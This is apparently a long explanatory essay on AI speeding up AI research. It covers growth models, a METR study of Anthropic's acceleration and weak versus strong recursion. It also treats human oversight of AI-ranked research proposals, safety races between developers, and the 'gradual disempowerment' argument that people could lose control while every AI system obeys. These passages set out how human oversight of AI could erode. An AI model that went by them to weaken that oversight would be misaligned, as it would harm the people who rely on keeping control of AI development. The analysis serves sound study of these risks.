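*A* is capability, *g* is its percentage growth per year, *L* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 52 percent, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy discoveries run out. If *b* is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of capability cuts the growth rate by 29 percent.

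Computer chips show how large the second effect can be. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chipmakers kept up the pace by hiring more researchers.

AI could change this by supplying its own researchers. Suppose research effort doubles whenever capability does. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*), so it rises with each doubling if *a* is greater than *b* and falls if *a* is smaller.

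| | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after one doubling | × 1.07 | × 0.87 |
| Length of the second doubling, if the first took a year | 11.2 months | 13.8 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 7.5 years | 20.2 years |

In the left-hand column, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years, so the model must stop holding before then. In the right-hand column, growth slows, but ten doublings in 20 years would still multiply capability by 1,024.

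The result depends on how much research effort each doubling of capability brings. Better models may also be cheaper to run, which would let a company run more copies as well as smarter ones. If *b* is 0.8, growth speeds up as long as research effort grows more than 2.5-fold each time capability doubles.

A shortage of computing power, however, slows progress, because AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as ideas to test. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally, so that *L* is the square root of their product, and the company's supply of chips is fixed. Doubling the thinking then raises *L* by only 41 percent. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.5, each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 0.87 instead of 1.07, so growth now slows. If the company also doubled its chips each time, growth would speed up again. The people who approve the chip budget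 would therefore still have some control over the pace, even in a laboratory where AI did all the thinking.

The limit could be stricter than this. A project that needs 60 days of thought and coding and 40 days of training runs can never take less than 40 days, however fast the AI thinks. But good researchers waste fewer experiments, and some of their discoveries let the same chips train more models. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two versions of such a model to data from four AI companies. The first suggested that research labour can readily replace computing power, and the second that adding more of either helps little without more of both. Whitfill has since returned to the subject with Tom Cunningham, and one of METR's *Notes*, from July 2026, introduces a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

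All these models describe the pace of progress but not its direction. They represent capability as a single number and don't specify what the research is about. If one company worked on drug discovery and another on breaking computer systems, their curves would look the same as long as their exponents were identical. Finding out who chooses what a company researches requires looking inside the company.

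### METR at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their study on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw data on training, computing power and models that the company had not released. METR's own list of what they saw, which Mowshowitz reproduces, also includes staff numbers, the amount of code people merged, spending on agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information because it considered it too sensitive.

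The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

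METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae notes that this figure is also very uncertain. By that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else for about 0.2, so Anthropic might have been moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

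Anyone who looked only at released models could have missed much of this acceleration. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's technical document for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer internal models.

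Anthropic's own public account had been more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. That may have been literally true, since an AI contribution of about 0.7 is less than a doubling. But METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

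By the autumn, Anthropic was making a stronger claim to investors, warning in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. After reading the study, Ajeya Cotra of METR said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a separate analysis of where the company stood.

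People were still doing the most important work. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, and McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own." But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

### How far to trust the estimate

An index built from benchmarks favours tasks whose answers a program can check. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. In a separate study in March 2026, it found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. If models improve fastest at tasks a program can score, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness to researchers.

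The baseline could be misleading too. METR says that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate in 2026 look like an acceleration. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress across the field on three of four measures, and it offers a related explanation. Its data fitted best when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, had their own trend line. Those models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, partway through METR's baseline period, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from comparing a mixture of old and new methods with the new methods alone.

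According to Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, sceptics of the study included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The sceptics objected that the public evidence lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of the second objection. Ball points out that AI companies have also enormously increased the computing power they use to run finished models, which write the code, design the experiments and generate training data. Those costs are part of how AI speeds up research, so they don't show that AI had no effect, but a company would have to keep paying them to sustain it.

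METR's estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates it saw had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models could do in practice. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more data arrived and was not confident in its latest view.

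Outsiders can do little to settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the missing details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the acceleration is dangerous. Even so, the public has to rely on METR, which takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free access to the companies' models.

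### Eight times the code

The figures companies publish about their own staff are much larger than METR's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In the second quarter, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in the years before 2025. Anthropic warns that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

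Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that producing eight times as much code more than doubles an individual researcher's effective output, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no more long-winded. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The simplest model treats research as a mixture of coding and everything else. If coding makes up half the value and everything else stays the same, eight times the code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If coding makes up a quarter, the multiplier is about 1.7. The answer depends heavily on how much of research is coding, and on whether engineers are now writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

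Estimates from surveys are even higher. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast in October, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. Experienced programmers had misjudged their own speed in METR's 2025 experiment, which randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks. They believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

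METR had raised the same problem in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. For example, a staff survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation, which is roughly what it reported six months later.

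Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a way to test such claims. If AI makes employees four times as productive, the company should value it as much as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. The paper judges it very unlikely that Anthropic's systems were that valuable. *My picture of the present in AI*, written outside the companies before Mythos was announced, estimates that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

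An engineer could honestly report a huge improvement in her own work while her company's progress only doubled. In the version of the feedback model with a fixed stock of chips, for example, 12 times as much thinking raises the growth rate to only 2.1 times its earlier level (12^0.3). The match with METR's estimate proves nothing, because the model's exponents are invented.

### Who specifies the task?

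METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, and Ball asks who specifies those tasks. He suspects it is usually human researchers, working towards objectives that managers and executives have set. He distinguishes weak recursion, where a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, where a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Iron and railways are examples of weak recursion, because smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the material for new railways. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, strong recursion has never happened.

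By this account, METR found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. Ball works at OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and uses AI in the same way, though he writes in a personal capacity. He thinks people should stay in control "not just in name but in actual fact," and that leaving AI to develop its successors with little practical oversight would be a bad idea. But he objects to treating all use of AI in AI research as if it amounted to that, partly because companies also rely on AI for monitoring and alignment work.

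The companies' own measures mostly support his reading, though one points towards a change. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Humans still supervise the research that Claude "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Research was still far from running itself. If Claude had done 26 percent of the work instantly and given no help with the rest, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would have taken as long as before. If METR is right that AI accounts for most of a near-doubling in speed, much of that gain must come from Claude's help with work that people lead.

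OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text. METR noted on 24 November that the logarithm of the models' perplexity, which falls as their predictions improve, had dropped several times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Lower perplexity shows that basic training improved, but not whether AI was responsible, because larger models and more data would also lower it. METR asked for more data to help interpret the figures.

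Choosing questions may be one of the last parts of research to be automated. The Attack Surface, a newsletter that draws on interviews with AI researchers, points out that there is no answer key for which hypotheses will prove promising, so developers have no obvious reward to train on. Even experienced scientists cannot reliably pick the ideas that will transform a field. But this also means that a machine needs only modest judgement to match them, and a company with enough chips could try a thousand mediocre ideas and keep the ones that raise a score.

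The people directing research may also find it hard to tell weak recursion from strong. Suppose agents write 200 research proposals a week, a model ranks them, and the head of a team reads the top ten and approves three. The approval records would show a human in charge, but she never saw the other 190 proposals. If the ranking favours projects that will raise benchmark scores, her choices will too, and another person in her job might have approved nearly the same programme. Unlike Ball's iron and railways, a system that proposes experiments helps decide what people build with it.

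She could recover some control by also reading ten proposals chosen at random from those the model ranked low. She would see what the model was discarding and could change the ranking when she disagreed. This takes a little time, which a company in a hurry may not want to spend, and it works only while she can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

Weak recursion can also cause trouble without ever becoming strong. Ball accepts that it could make capabilities rise faster than they ever have, with greater risks in areas such as cryptography and biology. An article on Noahpinion raises the possibility of jumps like the one in Mythos's hacking skills coming every week or even every day. At that pace, people might still choose all the questions, but they would have very little time to look at one answer before choosing the next question.

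### How soon?

Forecasts of when AI research will be automated differ by years, and some of the difference comes from what the forecasters count. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. In February 2026, Kwa published a model with only eight parameters that projected 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. METR's study later persuaded many people to expect automation sooner.

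Projections from Anthropic's index depend heavily on the choice of curve. If Claude's share was exactly 1 percent in February and kept rising in a straight line, it would pass half in February 2027 and reach 100 percent a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes half in October 2026 and 95 percent in March 2027. Two published figures are too few to tell which curve is right. Both curves also assume that each task is about as easy to hand over as the last, but companies presumably began with the easy ones.

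Forecasters have underestimated progress too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected research to speed up by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. This is some reason to take the earlier dates seriously, although faster-than-expected progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence of when AI will be able to specify tasks itself.

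Even if AI did 99 percent of the research work, people could still direct it. Choosing a question may take a person an hour and answering it may take a hundred, so people could make every important choice while doing 1 percent of the work. But they could also spend that 1 percent on routine paperwork while AI made the important choices.

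## Do markets and rivalry choose the direction?

The people who choose an AI company's research questions also have to pay for the research, so they have a strong reason to prefer questions whose answers will sell. Their freedom to choose other questions depends on how strongly profit determines what inventors work on, and on what happens to a company that ignores profit.

### How profit steers invention

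In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) asked why inventors help some workers more than others, whereas economists often treat technology as making every worker a little more productive.

Suppose inventors can design machines for either skilled or unskilled workers. If skilled workers are scarce, the goods they make are expensive, so inventors earn more from machines that help make those goods. Acemoglu calls this the price effect. But if skilled workers are plentiful, inventors can sell more machines to their employers. He calls this opposing effect the market-size effect.

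Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. If it is 2, a 1 percent rise in skilled wages relative to unskilled wages leads employers to use about 2 percent fewer skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a lecture for students at MIT, derives the relative reward for inventing for skilled workers:

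relative reward = constant × (*H*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

*H* is the number of skilled workers, *L* is the number of unskilled workers and σ is the elasticity. The formula holds existing technology fixed. If the number of skilled workers doubles relative to unskilled ones, it gives these results:

| Elasticity | Market-size effect | Price effect | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
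| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |

When skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other, extra skilled workers lower the price of their goods only a little, so inventors earn more by serving the larger group. When they can't, the price falls so much that inventors earn more by helping the scarcer group.

Acemoglu thinks the market-size effect helps explain why technology has favoured different people at different times. The number of unskilled workers grew rapidly in the late 18th and 19th centuries, and factories adopted interchangeable parts that replaced artisans. In the 20th century the number of educated workers grew, and new technology increasingly suited them.

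In the basic model, a well-meaning inventor changes very little. Suppose a charity pays for enough inventions for unskilled workers to double their stock relative to inventions for skilled workers. If the elasticity is 2, the reward for adding another invention for unskilled workers falls to 0.71 of its earlier level. Profit-seeking inventors then invent only for skilled workers until the old balance returns. The charity fails the test for control because the outcome would have been the same without it.

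Acemoglu also analyses a version in which each invention makes the next one of its kind easier to produce. In the extreme case, the charity's doubling would raise the reward for further research by 41%, and profit-seekers would follow the charity. An early push could then have a lasting effect on the direction of progress.

AI that writes code probably both makes money and speeds up AI research. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as a key driver of the company's growth, and Anthropic's engineers use Claude to build its next version. A better AI tool for nurses could do a lot of good, but it would not speed up AI research in the same way.

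### Machines that assist and machines that replace

Acemoglu applied this thinking to the history of work in *Power and Progress* (2023), written with the economist Simon Johnson. They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology automatically raises wages. Le Grand Continent's *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024), a transcript of a lecture by Acemoglu, explains the error with a joke about a factory that employs one man and one dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. If better equipment doubles the factory's output, output per worker also doubles, but the owner has no reason to hire another worker.

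Even when a new machine makes workers more valuable, they may not be free to ask for a share of the gains. Medieval windmills raised productivity more than tenfold in some tasks, but landowners monopolised the mills and kept the gains. The cotton gin made fortunes in the American South, while conditions for most enslaved workers got worse. British factory workers' wages didn't grow steadily until the late 1840s, about 90 years into the Industrial Revolution.

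Acemoglu's favourable example is Henry Ford, who automated his car factories heavily but also created new jobs in maintenance, engineering and clerical work. Unions later won workers a share of the profits. From 1949 to 1975, average real wages in the United States grew by about 2.5 percent a year. After about 1980, employers kept automating but created fewer new tasks, and the real earnings of workers without a degree fell for decades. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo find that automation accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the changes in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2016. They compared demographic groups, so the figure could include the effects of other causes that hit the same groups. Sweden had access to the same machines, yet its wage inequality fell for at least part of that period.

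An AI company might prefer to build systems that replace workers because employers could pay more for them than for tools that assist workers. Suppose a clerk costs her employer $50,000 a year and does work worth about the same. An AI assistant that makes her 20 percent more productive is worth up to $10,000 a year, while a system that does her whole job is worth up to $50,000. The assistant would have to double her output to be worth as much, and her employer would need a use for the extra work. If the employer also pays a 10 percent payroll tax, replacing her saves $55,000, but the assistant is still worth only $10,000.

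The economist Anton Korinek thinks governments should change this calculation. In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek (2019) points out that the "invisible hand" theorem, which economists often use to defend markets, does not cover innovation. It shows that under ideal conditions a market uses existing resources efficiently. An inventor has no reason to count the friendships and sense of purpose that the clerk loses with her job, since nobody buys or sells them separately.

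Korinek's proposals in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* include lower taxes on labour, publicly funded research that takes account of likely effects on workers, and a say for employees in what their company adopts. He contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs, with headsets that guide a less skilled worker through a complicated repair. Many products both replace workers and assist them. A coding assistant helps a senior engineer and also lets her company avoid hiring a junior one, so an official who wanted to tax only replacement would struggle to decide what to tax.

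This kind of steering may also be useful only for a time. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that its benefits grow as machines begin to devalue labour, then shrink beyond a critical point, after which governments do better to redistribute income. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) reaches a similar result for a tax on robots. In its model, the tax is worthwhile only while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still in the labour force, and the best tax is zero once they retire.

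### Why careful developers might race

Profit can make a product attractive without forcing anyone to build it, but rivalry adds the threat that someone else will. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose either to be careful or to race by skipping safety work that would delay a release. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
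| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful.

If a government fines each developer 1.5 for racing, racing yields 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against one that races, while being careful still yields 3 and 1. Each developer then does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

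The developers might avoid a race without a government if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other races, and then races in every later round. A developer that races first gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so staying careful is at least as good as racing if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. This breaks down if a developer can't tell whether its rival is racing, or if it believes that the current round will decide everything, as someone who expects an intelligence explosion might.

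The game would change again if racing together caused a disaster that left both developers with 0. A developer that expected its rival to race would then do better to be careful and get 1, while the developer that worried less about disaster would get 4. Korinek describes a similar race to the bottom in ordinary business, where the people with the fewest scruples take the opportunities that others refuse, which he says cynical economists call "comparative advantage in immorality."

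In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams that can vary in their degree of caution. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

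With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is

safety = lead/enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took any more care than this, its rival would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. A team with a lead of 0.2 therefore avoids disaster 20 percent of the time when enmity is 1, 40 percent of the time when enmity is 0.5, and always when enmity is 0.2 or less.

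In the model, knowing the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to 0.33, because leads are often small. Public measurements of how fast a company is moving, such as METR's study of Anthropic, could have the same effect. But the model leaves out regulators and the public, who could use the information to slow the teams down.

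### What Anthropic did

Anthropic's policy on pausing came to resemble this model. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore allows more caution when Anthropic is far ahead than when the race is close.

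In November, however, Anthropic delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks. In the two-developer game, a company does worst when it alone is careful. The delay may be too short for Anthropic to lose its place, and its executives may have hoped that rivals would follow. Either way, they still had some freedom to choose despite the competition.

In the same month, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list its shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private sales of shares, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If investors want a dollar of annual profit for every $30 of market value, Anthropic will have to earn $50 billion a year. Its adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, on revenue of $16.3 billion.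 Managers who turn down a profitable product will now have to justify the decision to shareholders who paid for very rapid growth.

Anthropic's executives have a personal interest in that growth too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the combined stake of Amodei and his six co-founders at nearly $150 billion. It also lists Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC among the buyers in the private sale. These companies make chips or parts for AI computers, so if Anthropic's future models need more of that hardware, they gain from both their sales and their shares in Anthropic.

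Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The shares still closed 17 percent above the offer price. Shareholders can lose only what they paid, even if an accident does far more damage to other people, so the share price leaves out much of the risk.

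Spending on equipment adds to the pressure. Israel National News reports that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of the year and about $5 billion in the third quarter. That is about 42 cents for every dollar of revenue. Tom's Hardware reported after the first-quarter results of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that they planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 percent in a year. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre needs customers to fill it, even if the company might prefer to build something else by the time the centre opens.

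OpenAI, by contrast, put off its own listing until 2027 after Altman cited safety concerns, according to the Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026). But it was still competing for money. The Paypers reports that in October OpenAI was hurrying to secure private investors before Anthropic listed, and was telling them that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so both figures should be treated with caution. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models and said it might cut them again.

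Markets can slow AI down as well as speed it up. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but at $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Investors mostly worried about debt and whether the spending would pay off. A loss of confidence like that could stop more data centres than any safety campaign, even if nobody had decided that the technology was dangerous.

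### The race with China

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He sees no meaningful regulation of either, so only money and physical resources limit them. The national race also weakens fines as a remedy for the commercial one, because no government has the authority to fine both countries for racing.

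Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the United States has to stay ahead. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, he warns that AI could help authoritarian governments with surveillance and censorship, and that China may be dangerously overconfident about controlling the technology. If he is right about the overconfidence, the version of the game with a shared disaster applies, and the country that sees the danger more clearly has a reason to give way. NonZero Newsletter is more hopeful. It uses game theory to argue that AI, like a pandemic, is a threat that should lead rival countries to cooperate out of self-interest.

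Neither view explains why the race would determine the direction of AI as well as its pace. Rhodes writes that China already has advanced AI and is concentrating on robotics and industrial efficiency. If he is right, the United States and China are building somewhat different things despite their rivalry. An American official who says that China leaves no choice may be right about speed, but would still need to explain why the United States has to build, for example, chatbots for lonely teenagers.

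### Is the direction already fixed?

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own path, which people can do little to change. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, and say that barriers can delay the water but can't stop it.

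Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, bureaucrats and a monarch after more than 10,000 years apart.

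This is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but it is weaker evidence about what people do with an invention. Ancient Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. A determinist could reply that circumstances decided this, but in a modern economy the circumstances include taxes, patents and liability law, which people can change.

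Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restrained some technologies. They say countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and spread despite efforts to stop them. They argue that human cloning, an apparent exception, would take decades to produce any advantage. These distinctions are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can say of almost any abandoned technology that it had a substitute or that its benefits were slow to appear.

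They expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They therefore expect companies that use AI only to assist people to lose to companies that do without people. By their reasoning, though, governments could restrain full automation if assisted workers did nearly as well for nearly the same price. How close assisted workers come probably varies by job. A warehouse may gain a lot by removing its last worker, while a school may gain very little.

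The Cosmos Institute calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism" and considers it closer to faith than to a law of history. It suggests building an AI equivalent of renewable energy, a technology powerful enough to compete but designed to keep people involved. This reply uses Barnett and colleagues' own premise that a good substitute makes restraint possible.

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave an older reply in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His example was Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, which installed expensive moulding machines in the 1880s. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled men they replaced, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then McCormick had used them to destroy the moulders' union, as he had intended. A theory in which the most efficient method always wins cannot easily explain that purchase.

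Winner thought some technologies limit people's choices. An atomic bomb, for example, practically requires a strict chain of command. But he separated the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design, and he warned that the early freedom to choose disappears as money, equipment and habits build up around the technology. The version of Acemoglu's model in which inventions build on one another supports the same conclusion mathematically. Both suggest that a delay can change more than when a technology arrives. If oversight methods improve during a five-year delay, people will have more choices when the technology arrives.

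### Who benefits from helplessness?

Rhodes thinks the public's belief that no one is in control benefits company leaders, who can use it to keep going when they have a stock-market listing ahead of them, and politicians, who can use it to avoid regulating. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* similarly calls the idea of superintelligence an "accountability sink", because talk of what a future machine might decide distracts people from what its makers are doing today. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the industry has been allowed to present technical progress as something like a law of nature.

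In the two-developer game, each developer is right that being careful alone would leave it worse off, however convenient that claim may be. But developers can change the outcome by acting together, and a government could change the payoffs for all of them.

Rhodes also complained in September that Amodei and others kept issuing warnings without changing course, as if they couldn't control their own companies. Anthropic's six-week delay in November makes the complaint a little out of date, but it also supports his larger point that they had some control all along.

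### Do markets only add up what people want?

A defender of markets could accept all this and still say that the public chooses the direction, because people buy the AI tools they find useful and companies build more of what people buy. Korinek partly agrees, since prices reflect some of society's values. If enough shoppers insist on eggs from humanely kept hens, for example, farmers will supply them.

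But shoppers can act only on what they know, and companies can hide a lot. Influence in a market also depends on spending, so a bank that spends $10 million on AI has as much influence as 50,000 households that spend $200 each. Markets also leave out anything that people don't trade, as Danzig observed of prices.

People may also buy something they wish did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to give up their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave the app, themselves included. A company that looked only at how many students used TikTok would conclude that they wanted it. An accountant who buys an AI agent because her competitors have one could be in the same position, although nobody seems to have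 tested this for AI agents.

Kornbluh (2026), who ran the National AI Office in the White House, argues in *Democracy should have the keys* that a handful of companies now control the chips, cloud, models and apps, and that their incentives differ from the public interest. If she is right, customers have only the limited freedom that Daly described.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that even when companies consult the public, they ask only how people would adjust AI. Anthropic and a nonprofit organisation once gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but the company decided what to do with their answers. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build AI that could replace them. The article confidently predicts that the public would say no, which is a guess that a referendum or an election could test. A customer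 can only decline to buy the product, and her employer may install it anyway.

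## Can people lose influence while every system obeys?

Customers have a little power over what companies make because they can spend their money elsewhere. Most people get that money by working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI did the work instead, people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction or tried to seize control.

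### Why institutions serve people

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
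4. The systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with a cup of coffee. A person in a rich city can reliably buy one, even though nobody designed the system to look after her. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee because she can pay for it, and she can pay mainly because she does something useful for other people.

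Even brutal governments have needed people to grow food, fight and keep records, which limited how badly they could treat everyone at once. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

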